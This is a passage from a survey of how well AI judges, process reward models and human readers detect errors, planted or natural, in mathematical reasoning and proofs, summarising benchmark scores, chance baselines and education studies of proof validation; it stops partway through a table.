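Neither kind of score measures whether a judge can pick solutions with right answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends reporting a step-level score as well, such as ProcessBench's F1 or the PRM-Score, which a later dataset called Socratic-PRMBench also uses. Song and colleagues had seven process reward models each choose the best of eight solutions to a problem. Math-Shepherd chose a solution with the right answer 74.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B did so 73.4% of the time,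 although their PRM-Scores were 47.0 and 65.5. Across the seven models, the two measures were almost uncorrelated, but the accuracy of their choices ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1%, so there was little variation for the PRM-Score to predict.

### What random guessing scores

A judge looking for the first error in a chain of *n* steps has *n* + 1 possible answers, one for each step and one for "no error". If it picks one at random, it is right with probability 1/(*n* + 1), whether or not the chain contains an error. Both accuracies in ProcessBench's formula, and therefore the F1, are then 1/(*n* + 1), which is about 17% for five steps, 10% for nine and 4% for 24.

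A guesser can do a little better by choosing how often to say "no error". If it does so with probability *p* and otherwise picks a step at random, then *b* = *p* and *a* = (1 − *p*)/*n*. For nine steps, F1 peaks at 12.5% when *p* = 1/4, while *p* = 1/2 gives 10% again. Guessing early steps more often could raise the score further, since many of the errors in ProcessBench come in the first few steps.

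Scores on chains of different lengths are therefore hard to compare. GPT-4 found the exact error location in 44% of BIG-Bench Mistake's arithmetic chains and 17% of its bracket chains when it judged each chain as a whole. The arithmetic score is between two and three times chance, while the lower bracket score is more than four times chance.

A judge that labels each step by coin flip gets half the steps right, however long the chain is. But if it accepts a chain only when it accepts every step, it accepts a nine-step chain just once in 512 times. It would flag nearly every such chain, and its balanced F1 on verdicts would be below 1%.

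Published chance levels don't always match the task. Pandit and colleagues define random guessing as 50% accuracy on both flawed and correct solutions, and they use the same level for identifying the first error. But a judge that guessed would rarely name the exact step, and for solutions with about nine steps, chance is nearer 10% than 50%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B therefore scored well above chance with its F1 of 37.3%, which Pandit and colleagues describe as far below random.

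Song and colleagues likewise give random guessing a PRM-Score of 50 and say that some models did worse. But with 16% of steps wrong and equal weights, a coin flip at each step would score about 43. Math-Shepherd's 47.0 is slightly above that, and about what accepting every step would score.

### The best scores so far

These are the highest scores found for each dataset:

| Dataset | What the score measures | Best score | Judge | Date |
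|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | PRM-Score | 68.8 | o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | January 2025 |
| PRMBench | First-error accuracy | 48.6% | Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 |
| BIG-Bench Mistake | Exact location, by task | 64.3% to 92.0% | o3 | February 2026 |
| ProcessBench | F1 | 87.9% | o1-mini | December 2024 |
| Hard2Verify | Verdict, balanced accuracy | 89.7% | GPT-5 | October 2025 |
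| Hard2Verify | First error, F1 | 75.7% | GPT-5 | October 2025 |
| AdvancedMathBench | Verdict with reason and location, F1 | 65.1% | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | July 2026 |

PRM800K is left out because researchers mainly use it for training. The BIG-Bench Mistake scores come from *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026). o3 scored at least 82.7% on every task except word sorting, where it got 64.3%. In 2023, GPT-4's best overall score was 52.9%. Smaller reasoning models such as QwQ-32B also did well on arithmetic and shuffled objects, so those two tasks no longer distinguish models that are good at finding errors from those that are very good at it.

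Several of the best scores belong to old models. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four much newer ones in October 2026. On ProcessBench, the best of the four was Claude Sonnet 5 with 84.9%, below o1-mini's 87.9%. On Hard2Verify verdicts, the best was Claude Fable 5.1 with 86.0%, below GPT-5's 89.7%. These results don't show that newer models are worse at finding errors, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used a different prompt, which asks for a label on every step, and limited how long the Claude models could think.

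The scores also suggest that ProcessBench is nearly saturated. A model with only 4 billion parameters, trained on PRM800K, scored 83.0%, within two points of Claude Sonnet 5. Some of the remaining disagreements could be due to labeling errors, given how often the experts needed a fourth or fifth opinion.

PRMBench's labels may limit scores even more. The four newer models had first-error accuracies between 47.1% and 48.6%, and an untrained 4-billion-parameter model had 42.5%. On Hard2Verify verdicts, the newer models all scored above 80%, and the same small model scored 37.1%. If PRMBench's labels were sound, the stronger judges should lead by more than about six points there. The narrow gap may be partly because a judge looking for mathematical errors has no reason to object to a redundant but true step.

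Three volunteers with bachelor's degrees labelled 450 of the PRMBench solutions and got a PRM-Score of 83.8, 15 points above o1-mini. Nobody has published a PRM-Score for the newer models in these tests, so that gap is weak evidence of how current judges compare with people.

### When the verdict is right but the reason is wrong

Suppose a proof has a misprint at step 2 and a fatal error at step 7. A judge that objects to the misprint and rejects the proof has reached the right verdict, but it may have missed the fatal error. The proof would still be invalid after the misprint was corrected.

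AdvancedMathBench measures how often this happens by scoring each judge twice. The first score depends only on whether the judge accepts or rejects the proof. For the second, another model compares the judge's whole response with the expert's analysis, including the location of the error and the explanation. Both scores use the harmonic mean of the accuracies on valid and invalid proofs.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason | F1, verdict only | F1, with reason |
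|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 76.0% | 64.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 74.1% | 65.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 54.4% | 51.0% |
| Average of 11 settings | 85.3% | 57.5% | 45.2% | 66.8% | 57.8% |

When judges also had to give the right reason and location, average accuracy on invalid proofs fell by 12.3 points and F1 by 9.0. So in about a fifth of the correct rejections, the judges didn't identify what was wrong with the proof. Accuracy on valid proofs hardly changed, because a valid proof has no fatal error to explain.

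The stricter score also changes the comparison between judges. GPT-5.5 rejected nearly twice as many invalid proofs as Claude Opus 4.8, but a quarter of its rejections were for the wrong reason, compared with about 8% of Claude's. A judge that objects more often will sometimes reject an invalid proof by luck, and a score based only on verdicts counts those rejections as correct.

The model that grades the explanations, gpt-oss-120b, is one of the weaker judges in the test. Grading is much easier than judging because the model is given the expert's analysis, and it agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time. But it treats that analysis as complete, so a judge that found a real fatal error the expert had overlooked would probably get no credit.

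Scoring a judge's explanations may also help in training. The researchers trained one copy of a judge with rewards for correct verdicts alone, and another with rewards that also depended on the explanation. They then scored only the verdicts of both copies on 94 proofs that neither had seen. The copy trained with rewards for explanations rejected 72.1% of the invalid proofs, and the other rejected 67.3%. With so few proofs, the difference could be due to chance. After further training, their judge reached an F1 of 82.1% on verdicts when a proof was accepted only if eight separate checks all accepted it, compared with 70.6% for GPT-5.5 on the same proofs.

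## How well AI judges find planted errors

AI judges catch anywhere from almost none to about 95% of planted errors. They tend to do well when the chain is short or the question points them to the changed step. They do badly when the edit is small, the chain is long and the final answer is still right.

### An audit of a judge inside a metric

Researchers often score a model by Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts reaches the right answer. Lucky guesses therefore count as successes. Under a stricter metric, CoT-Pass@k (CoT is short for "chain of thought"), an AI judge reads every solution with a right answer, and only those whose reasoning it approves count. The judge assesses each solution three times, and the majority verdict is used.

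The stricter metric is useful only if the judge notices bad reasoning, which Taşaltı and colleagues tested in September 2026. They started with 720 solutions that reached the right answer. Two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B (both March 2026), had written them in thinking mode, which produces long chains. The problems came from AIME 2026, an American competition, in English and in Turkish and Portuguese translations, from a 2026 Turkish olympiad, and from Portuguese school exams. A program made four altered copies of each solution, each with one of these edits:

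- change one number, 40% to 70% of the way through the chain, to a close but wrong value
- delete the last quarter of the chain and attach the right answer to what remains
- change only the final answer
- change the answer's value wherever it occurs, in the chain as well as at the end

Three judges assessed all 3,600 versions. DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B both date from April 2026. R1-distill, an 8-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1, dates from May 2025 and is the judge that the creators of CoT-Pass@k used. The last three columns give the share of solutions each judge accepted:

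| Version | Chain | Final answer | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Intact | Right | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed | Altered | Right | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter deleted | Altered | Right | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the answer changed | Intact | Wrong | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Answer changed throughout | Altered to match | Wrong | 25% | 54% | 62% |

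When the answer is still right, a judge can object only to the chain, so the design separates checking the steps from checking the answer. Changing a number in the chain had no measurable effect on any judge. Deleting the last quarter of the chain left a visible gap but lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points. Some of the shortened chains may still have been complete, because a model in thinking mode often finds the answer early and uses the rest of the chain to check it.

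When only the answer is wrong, a judge can notice that it doesn't match the chain, or can solve the problem again and get a different result. Changing the value throughout the chain removes the mismatch but adds false steps. For example, 100 + 104 = 204 becomes 100 + 104 = 205. A judge that checked every step would reject nearly all of these solutions. But V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted more of them than when only the answer was wrong, so some of their rejections in that case must have depended on the mismatch.

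Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that the verdicts of Qwen3.6 and V4-Flash depend mainly on whether the chain agrees with the answer. This fits Qwen3.6 better than V4-Flash, which still rejected 75% of the solutions whose chain agreed with the wrong answer. V4-Flash may have solved many of the problems itself. R1-distill accepted most wrong answers whether or not the chain matched them.

When the wrong answer ran through the whole chain, Qwen3.6 accepted the solution more often if that answer was close to the right one. It accepted 71% of these solutions when the answer was within 1% of the right one, but 26% when it was more than double the right one. A judge that had worked out the exact answer would reject both kinds of solution, so Qwen3.6 may often have checked only whether the answer was plausible.

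### Whether one changed number deserves rejection

One altered number doesn't always make a long solution wrong. On four of the five problem sets, the median chain had between 12,000 and 24,000 tokens. Chains of that length usually contain trial values, abandoned attempts and repeated checks. Changing "try n = 17" to "try n = 18" may not introduce a false statement, and an error in an abandoned attempt doesn't affect the argument. Taşaltı and colleagues did not alter any number that appeared in the question or the answer, but did not check by hand whether later steps used the numbers they changed.

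The judge's instructions allow less leniency. The judge must look for errors, including arithmetic ones, even if the final answer is right, and approve a solution only if its reasoning is free of errors. A judge that follows these instructions should reject a solution with a false calculation that the writer never corrects, even if nothing else in the solution depends on it.

Harmless edits also can't explain the whole result. Suppose a share h of the edits introduces real errors, and the judge catches a share d of those errors in solutions it would otherwise accept. Its acceptance rate then falls from A to A(1 − hd). Given the data, a fall of more than 1.5 percentage points is unlikely for V4-Flash and Qwen3.6. If half of the edits introduced real errors, these judges caught at most about 3% of those errors. Even if only one in ten did, the judges caught at most about a sixth of them.

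The audit counts only verdicts, not the objections before them, so a judge may have noticed some of the changed numbers and excused them. Length alone does not explain why judges accepted these errors, although accuracy often falls as proofs get longer. The Portuguese exams had much shorter chains, with a median of 3,700 tokens, and changing a number also moved acceptance by no more than four points there.

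The judges do respond to some features of the reasoning. When the researchers applied CoT-Pass@k to ordinary solutions with right answers, Qwen3.6 rejected 38% of those by Qwen2.5 models (2024) but only 5% of those by Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models (2026). The older models' solutions may contain flaws that are easier to see than a changed digit. Nobody labelled these solutions, so we don't know how many rejections were correct.

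As a result, the metric adds little for newer models. With 64 attempts per problem, CoT-Pass@64 averaged 19.7 points below Pass@64 for the Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 points below for the newer ones. Part of the remaining difference comes from the judge running out of tokens before reaching a verdict. Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes such a metric publish how its judge responds to planted errors that leave the final answer correct.

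### One wrong step in a short chain

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) found much higher detection rates. They took 450 solutions from PRM800K in which human labellers had marked every step correct and useful. The median solution had 13 steps. A language model then rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from the step before, for example by reversing a comparison, swapping two quantities or misapplying a rule.

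Three AI judges from 2025 each did two tasks. In the first, the judge saw the solution up to and including the rewritten step and had to decide whether that last step followed. In the second, it saw the whole solution and had to name the first step that didn't follow, or report that there was none. Each judge also did both tasks with the original step in place, which gives its rate of false alarms.

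| Judge | One step: errors flagged | One step: false alarms | Whole chain: errors flagged | Whole chain: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

The high detection rates for whole chains are partly due to over-reporting, since each judge also reported an error in at least 40% of the clean chains. Locating the error was harder than detecting it. o4-mini named the exact step in 68.0% of the corrupted chains, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 55.8%.

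The judges were less likely to flag a given step when they read the whole chain. If o4-mini had objected to each correct step independently at a rate of 10.4%, it would have flagged about 76% of clean 13-step chains. The same calculation gives 99% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A judge may therefore object to a step when asked about it alone, even if it accepts that step as part of a finished solution.

All three judges caught 79.8% of the replacements, which Mittal and Arike take as evidence that the edits break the argument. The remaining fifth may include errors that are harder to catch, as well as replacements that left the step acceptable.

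These results look better than the audit's for several reasons:

- In the one-step task, the judge doesn't have to search, because the question is about the changed step.
- Thirteen steps are far less to read than 12,000 tokens.
- A rewritten step usually makes a clear false claim, while the audit changed a single number by a small amount.
- Human labellers had approved every original step as useful, so an edit was less likely to land in an aside.
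- The judges in *C2-Faith* objected much more readily. In the audit they rejected only 2% to 10% of clean solutions.

A judge's readiness to object can't explain the whole difference. o4-mini flagged corrupted chains 54 percentage points more often than clean ones, while changing a number had no measurable effect in the audit.

Mittal and Arike also deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and had the judges score each solution's completeness from 0 to 4. Even with 70% of those steps missing, the average score was around 3. This probably means the judges overlooked gaps, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which was also one of the judges, and because a capable reader may not need every small step of a school or competition solution.

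### Newer models and flawed solutions with right answers

Newer models do better at finding flaws behind a right answer, but they still miss some. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, made 1,001 flawed solutions to school and competition problems, each with the right answer at the end. They used four kinds of flaw:

- The problem lacks a fact that the solution uses, such as the number of students in a class.
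- The solution's steps are in random order.
- An essential step is missing.
- The argument is circular, or asserts the answer in impressive language without deriving it.

Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaw. All nine could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems themselves. The table gives the share of flawed solutions that received a 3:

| Model | Year | Flawed solutions graded 3 |
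|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2024 | 74.8% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 21.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 16.6% |

The other four models, GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 (all 2026), fell in between. Every model gave a 3 to sound solutions at least 90.5% of the time, and a score below 3 to solutions with both wrong reasoning and a wrong answer at least 97.4% of the time.

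The models usually caught circular arguments, but many did badly on shuffled steps and all did badly on missing ones. Some of these failures may reflect disagreement about what counts as a flaw. In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The flawed solution calculates 60 − 20 = 40 and then gives the distance between the stops as 25 miles, omitting the step 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek-R1 noticed the omission, called it minor and gave the solution a 3. Someone who counts only false claims as errors would agree with that grade.

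The grading instructions included a shuffled solution with a grade of 1, so a model that gave such a solution a 3 was not following them. The instructions mentioned "logical leaps" as a serious flaw, but none of the six worked examples lost points for a missing step. People given the same instructions also scored close to chance on missing steps.

A circular solution can still contain a valid argument. In one problem, Jeff has twice as many cars as trucks and 60 vehicles in total. The circular solution invokes a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", but it also includes the statement that 20 is the only number that makes 60 when added to its double. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution a 3 and credited it with the equation t + 2t = 60. Sun and colleagues call this a rationalization because that equation never appears in the solution. But the statement about 20 is true and establishes the answer,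 so the grade is defensible.

Sun and colleagues argue that the right answer itself biases the models toward accepting flawed solutions. They took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer. This reversed between 50.5% and 87.3% of verdicts, depending on the model. Reversal rates were similar when they left the text unchanged and replaced only the model's internal activations for the answer with those the wrong answer had produced.

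The experiment shows that the answer affects the verdict, but making the answer wrong also adds a new error. A model that rejects the altered solution may have found that error and missed the original flaw. Yeadon and colleagues swapped the reference answers, which gives better evidence of bias because the solution stayed the same.

Process reward models had a similar weakness. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (2025) flagged 93.8% of solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of flawed solutions with right answers. It caught 91% of circular solutions but only 49% of solutions with a missing step.

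Sun and colleagues suggest that the way developers label training data could contribute. To label a step, developers often have a language model continue from it several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. If the language model fills in a missing step as it continues, the solution looks sound and the reward model learns to accept the gap.

### Errors that people planted in olympiad proofs

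*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tests whether AI judges give flawed proofs the right number of points. In October 2026, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues released its benchmark, Trojan-Bench, whose main part contains 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. To make each one, a person took a correct solution, chose a target grade from 0 to 7, and planted errors that would lower the score to that grade under a marking scheme from MathArena, a project that tests models on competition problems.

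Logical gaps were the most common type of error, with 27 cases, followed by 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors, 8 calculation errors and 6 incomplete justifications. Nearly half of the errors were gaps or incomplete justifications, and people can disagree about how serious these are. The two human graders gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%.

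Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models. They measured agreement with the human grades by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical grades and about 0 for chance, and which penalizes large differences most. The two human graders scored 0.76 against each other. Some judges received a reference solution and the marking scheme, and some received neither:

| Judge | Year | Agreement with both | Average error in points | Agreement with neither | Average error in points |
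|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking | 2026 | 0.63 | −0.6 | 0.40 | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 2025 | 0.61 | +0.3 | 0.46 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 0.56 | +1.0 | 0.44 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 2025 | 0.47 | +1.4 | 0.37 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2026 | 0.29 | +1.9 | 0.45 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.06 | +3.1 | 0.04 | +0.8 |

A positive error means the judge was too generous. Most judges were too generous when they had the marking scheme, as we would expect if they missed planted errors. Without the scheme, several were too strict.

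Qwen3.5-27B agreed more closely with the human graders when it had less information. Ospanov and colleagues found that the marking scheme can lead smaller models to award most of the points on each line. Planted errors may make this worse, because the flawed solution is an edited copy of a correct one, and a judge that looks for resemblance to the reference solution will find a lot of it.

Grades measure detection only indirectly. A judge can deduct the right number of points for the wrong reason, or find the planted error but disagree about how many points to deduct. The ranking of judges is also uncertain because it is based on only six problems.

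Errors in whole research papers are even harder to find. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to plant errors in machine-learning papers, each undermining a main claim, which gave 713 flawed papers. Five models from 2025 then listed the passages most likely to contain an error. GPT-5 did best, including the right passage among its first three guesses in 19.2% of cases and among its first ten in 39.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 21.5% with ten guesses. The original papers had passed peer review, but some guesses counted as wrong may have been real errors that the reviewers missed.

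### What improves detection

A more suitable prompt can help a judge find errors it would otherwise miss. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (April 2026) examines AI-written olympiad proofs with natural errors and reports two common failures in GPT-OSS-120B (2025), an open model. Sometimes the model repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it. At other times it repaired the proof without saying so and then judged the repaired version.

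They had Claude Code, an AI programming tool, search for prompts that would prevent these failures. One of the resulting prompts makes use of the second failure by instructing the judge to repair the proof and reject it if the repair is more than trivial. Across 140 flawed proofs, GPT-OSS-120B found all but 3 of the errors with at least one of 12 prompts. With the strictest prompt alone, it found 108.

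GPT-5 mini (2025) wrote the descriptions of the errors, and the researchers checked 15 of them. They tuned the prompts on these 140 proofs, so the success rate on new proofs could be lower. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B found 137 errors with the same prompts, but Qwen3.5-35B (2026) found only 90.

Single prompts wrongly rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, so rejecting a proof whenever any prompt produced an objection would cause too many false alarms. The researchers therefore made a second set of prompts for giving verdicts. They ran a general prompt five times and seven specialized prompts once each, and accepted a proof if at least 8 of the 12 responses accepted it.

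On the ProofBench proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, above that of GPT-5.2 (2025) and Gemini 3.1 Pro with ordinary prompts. The share of proofs on which it reached the same verdict three times in a row rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. The approach takes twelve calls per proof.

A stricter prompt can make a judge less accurate. One that demanded step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points because the model rejected many correct proofs.

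Checking a proof in blocks can reduce false alarms as well as missed errors. Barkallah and colleagues, who first published their method of rewriting a proof as short modules in May 2026 and later added results, compared it with an ordinary judge that reads the whole proof. They used three collections of natural errors:

| Collection | Judge | Result of checking in blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify, 200 olympiad-level solutions | GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | 28% fewer correct steps flagged per solution after eight runs, with about the same share of errors found |
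| 100 research papers whose authors later corrected an error | GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | More errors found and fewer false alarms, though both methods still missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight runs |
| 16 AI-written research-level proofs with 24 errors | GPT-5.5 (2026) | 66% of errors found in one run, against 54% for the ordinary judge |

The last gain is about three more errors, so it could be partly due to chance. But about the same share of GPT-5.5's objections were correct (77% against 76%), so it did not find more errors just by objecting more often. Running the ordinary judge eight times found hardly more of these errors than running it once, while repeating the block checks raised the share found to 71%.

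Part of the benefit comes from the rewriting. On Hard2Verify, a judge that read the rewritten proof all at once also did better than one that read the original. Checking the original steps one at a time worked less well than the full method.

Ospanov and colleagues tested a third approach on their planted errors. The judge first writes a justification for each of the eight possible grades, then repeatedly rates how fair a justified grade is. A program has the judge rate some grades more often, favoring those that look most promising or that it has tried least. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, agreement with the human grades rose from 0.46 with the best majority vote over 16 ordinary attempts to 0.63 with this method. For Qwen3.5-27B it rose from 0.41 to 0.57, but for DeepSeek-V4-Flash it stayed at 0.66. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, which rarely exist for new mathematics.

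## How well people find planted errors

Education researchers were giving people flawed proofs to check, a task they call proof validation, long before anyone tested AI judges this way. Most of these proofs contain natural errors made by students, but the researchers had analysed each flaw in advance, so they could record which flaws readers caught and what the readers looked at. Testing people on errors planted in AI-written solutions is newer, and the samples are small.

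### Students judging four arguments

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight undergraduates who were a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. Each student judged four arguments for the same theorem, which says that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too. Students from an earlier year had written the arguments for a take-home test. The last two columns give the number of students, out of eight, who judged each argument correctly:

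| Argument | What is wrong with it | First impression | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Uses n for two different numbers and never justifies that n is a multiple of 3 | 4 | 5 |
| (b) | Nothing | 5 | 8 |
| (c) | Goes straight from n × n = 3x to "3 divides n", which is what it has to prove | 4 | 6 |
| (d) | Assumes that n = 3m and shows that n² is a multiple of 3, which is the converse | 2 | 7 |

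At first, the students were right in 15 of 32 judgments and answered "unsure" in nine. Of their 23 definite verdicts, 15 were right, which is somewhat better than chance. Selden and Selden compare 15 of 32 to chance, but that total includes the "unsure" answers.

By the end of a second reading, the students were right in 26 of 32 judgments, up from 15. On the three flawed arguments, correct judgments rose from 10 of 24 to 18 of 24. Some of the gain could be luck, because the students had to give a definite verdict at the end. Nine guesses would produce four or five right answers, fewer than the overall gain of eleven.

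Most of the rest probably came from the interviewer, who taught the students' course. She answered questions about how proofs work and asked the students to explain their reasoning, but never told them whether an argument was valid. Students working alone might have kept their first answers. One student, for example, read (d) aloud and called it a proof. After several questions and half a minute of silence, the student decided it wasn't one, because its conclusion was about m instead of n.

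The students mostly checked details line by line. They noticed bad notation and false algebra, but only two saw that (d) proves the converse. Those two were also the only ones who had proved the theorem themselves at the start of the interview.

Argument (a) shows how a local error can distract a reader. One line contains four mistakes, but they don't affect whether the argument is a proof, because the next line only repeats an assumption. Most of the students spent a long time on the line with the mistakes and didn't seem to notice that it was irrelevant.

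Alcock and Weber ran a similar study in 2005 with a real-analysis proof that rests on an invalid inference. Weber (2008) reports that only six of the 13 undergraduates rejected the proof. With so few students, the true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 71%.

### What mathematicians do differently

*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) compared 18 first-year mathematics students with 12 research mathematicians. The participants judged Selden and Selden's four arguments and two other short proofs on a screen while hidden cameras tracked their eyes.

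All the mathematicians rejected a nine-line proof about prime numbers, but only 55% of the students did. The proof's fifth line is the false claim that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, since its only prime factor is 3. The rest of the logic is sound, so readers have to question this line to find the error.

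The mathematicians also reliably rejected (a) and (d), but they disagreed about the other proofs. Five of the 12 rejected (b), the argument that Selden and Selden consider valid, and the group split six to six on a proof involving the number e. One complained that (b) had most of the right ingredients in the wrong order, and another that the proof about e took a lot of calculus for granted. In Weber's own study, eight mathematicians had judged Selden and Selden's four arguments and were unanimous on only two. An expert who objects to a supposedly clean proof may have misread it or may have a stricter standard.

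The eye-tracking data suggest how the mathematicians found errors:

| | Students | Mathematicians |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reading time spent on formulas | 55% | 45% |
| Total time on formulas, all six proofs | 370 seconds | 349 seconds |
| Eye movements between lines, per proof | 53.3 | 78.8 |

The mathematicians and students spent about the same time on the formulas, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which contain most of the logic. The mathematicians also moved back and forth more between neighbouring lines. In the proof about primes, they did this mainly where a line needed a reason the proof didn't state. They made 14.9 more of these movements at such places than elsewhere, compared with 5.0 more for the students.

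Inglis and Alcock suggest that the mathematicians were looking for the missing reasons. This would help them catch invalid inferences. But eye movements show only where people look, and the mathematicians also knew more mathematics, so the study doesn't show whether students would catch more errors if they learned to read the same way.

The study does show that people's accounts of how they check a proof can be wrong. Mathematicians in earlier interviews had said they skim the whole proof before going through the details. The mathematicians in this study first looked at the last line about halfway through their reading time, which is too late for an initial skim. One said afterwards that she usually skims first, but her eye movements didn't match her description.

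### Six ways of presenting the same solution

Lim and colleagues tested whether the format of an AI-written solution affects how well people find a planted error. In their study, published in September 2026, GPT-5 solved each problem in six formats:

- a direct answer with little or no reasoning
- a plain chain of thought, written as a sequence of steps
- several separate chains, with the most common answer taken as the result
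- a plan followed by a solution that carries it out
- a list of smaller problems, solved in order
- a general template for problems of that type, applied to the problem at hand

The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format, and used nine of them to test error detection. Three were school arithmetic problems, three were logic or symbolic puzzles, and three were general-knowledge questions that required combining facts from several passages. The researchers planted one error in each of 42 solutions and checked the errors by hand. Each error was either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step.

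The 50 participants came from courses taught by one of the researchers. For the error-detection task, each saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without. They could name the step with the error, choose "no error" or say that they couldn't tell.

The published percentages come from small numbers of answers. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts by Wilson's method, which is suitable for small samples:

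| Format | Named the right step | Range | False alarms | Range | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 78–99% | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 2–24% | 11 |
| Smaller problems | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 71–97% | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 9–40% | 11 |
| Several chains | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 58–84% | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 7–20% | 0 |
| Direct answer | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 41–77% | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 4–31% | 3 |
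| Plan, then solution | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 37–76% | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 9–38% | 13 |
| Template | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 33–71% | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7–37% | 7 |

Five participants had no preference. The "several chains" format has more answers because participants judged three chains each.

The difference in localization between the plain chain and the template is too large to be chance alone. The percentages leave out participants who saw a flawed solution but didn't name a step. If we count them as failures, localization is 21 of 24 (88%) for the plain chain and 12 of 27 (44%) for the template, and the ranges still don't overlap.

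The differences in false alarms are much less certain. Lim and colleagues emphasize that participants preferred formats that led to more false alarms, but the most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, beat the plain chain by only two votes and had only three more false alarms. Lim and colleagues also counted "I cannot determine" as a report of an error, so some of the false alarms may only mean that participants were unsure.

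Participants' opinions sometimes matched their performance. They most often chose the format with smaller problems as the easiest for locating an error, and they located errors almost as well in it as in the best format, placing it second. The evidence that preference and performance differ is stronger for the plan followed by a solution, where participants named the right step only 57% of the time.

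Participants who found the right step often classified the error differently from the researchers. Across all formats, they chose the intended type in 43 of 109 cases. In the plan-then-solution format, none of the 12 who found the step did so. Some participants may have misunderstood the error, but the categories also overlap. For example, a reader could reasonably call a wrong number of apples either a bad calculation or a false premise.

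Several features of the study probably made the errors easier to find than they would be in practice:

- The solutions averaged about four steps, so a person who picked a step at random would be right about a quarter of the time.
- The problems were easy enough for GPT-5 to solve in every format.
- Each participant saw the same problem repeatedly. Someone who had worked out the answer in one format could use it to check the others, or could compare two versions and see where they differed.
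- About 43% of the solutions that participants judged contained an error, so it made sense to keep looking for one.

The confidence intervals are also too narrow, because they treat every answer as independent when the answers came from 50 people and nine problems. The comparison between formats isn't completely even, since the researchers planted errors in the general-knowledge questions only for the template and smaller-problems formats. This may have lowered the template's score, although the smaller-problems format did well with the same mix of questions.

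The results are good evidence that format can affect how well students find an error in a short, easy solution, but weak evidence about how often a specialist would find one in a long proof.

### Experts checking AI-written work

*FindTheFlaws* covers harder material but doesn't include human scores for planted errors in mathematics. Recchia and colleagues gave o3, an AI model, each of their 95 corrupted mathematics and science solutions along with the correct version. o3 identified the same first error as the reference label 90.5% of the time, which they report as an "expert baseline analog".

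They did the same with 191 flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions. Specialists, most with doctorates, had written or revised the solutions so that a non-expert with internet access might still believe them. Even with the correct solution for comparison, o3 identified the same first error in only 78.5% of them. How often people would find these errors is unknown.

They did measure people on other material. In the table, the last column gives the share of flawed items for which the expert's description of the problem matched the reference description, according to an AI grader:

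| What the experts checked | Flawed items recognized | Correct items accepted | Problem matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programs | 98% | 99% | Not measured |
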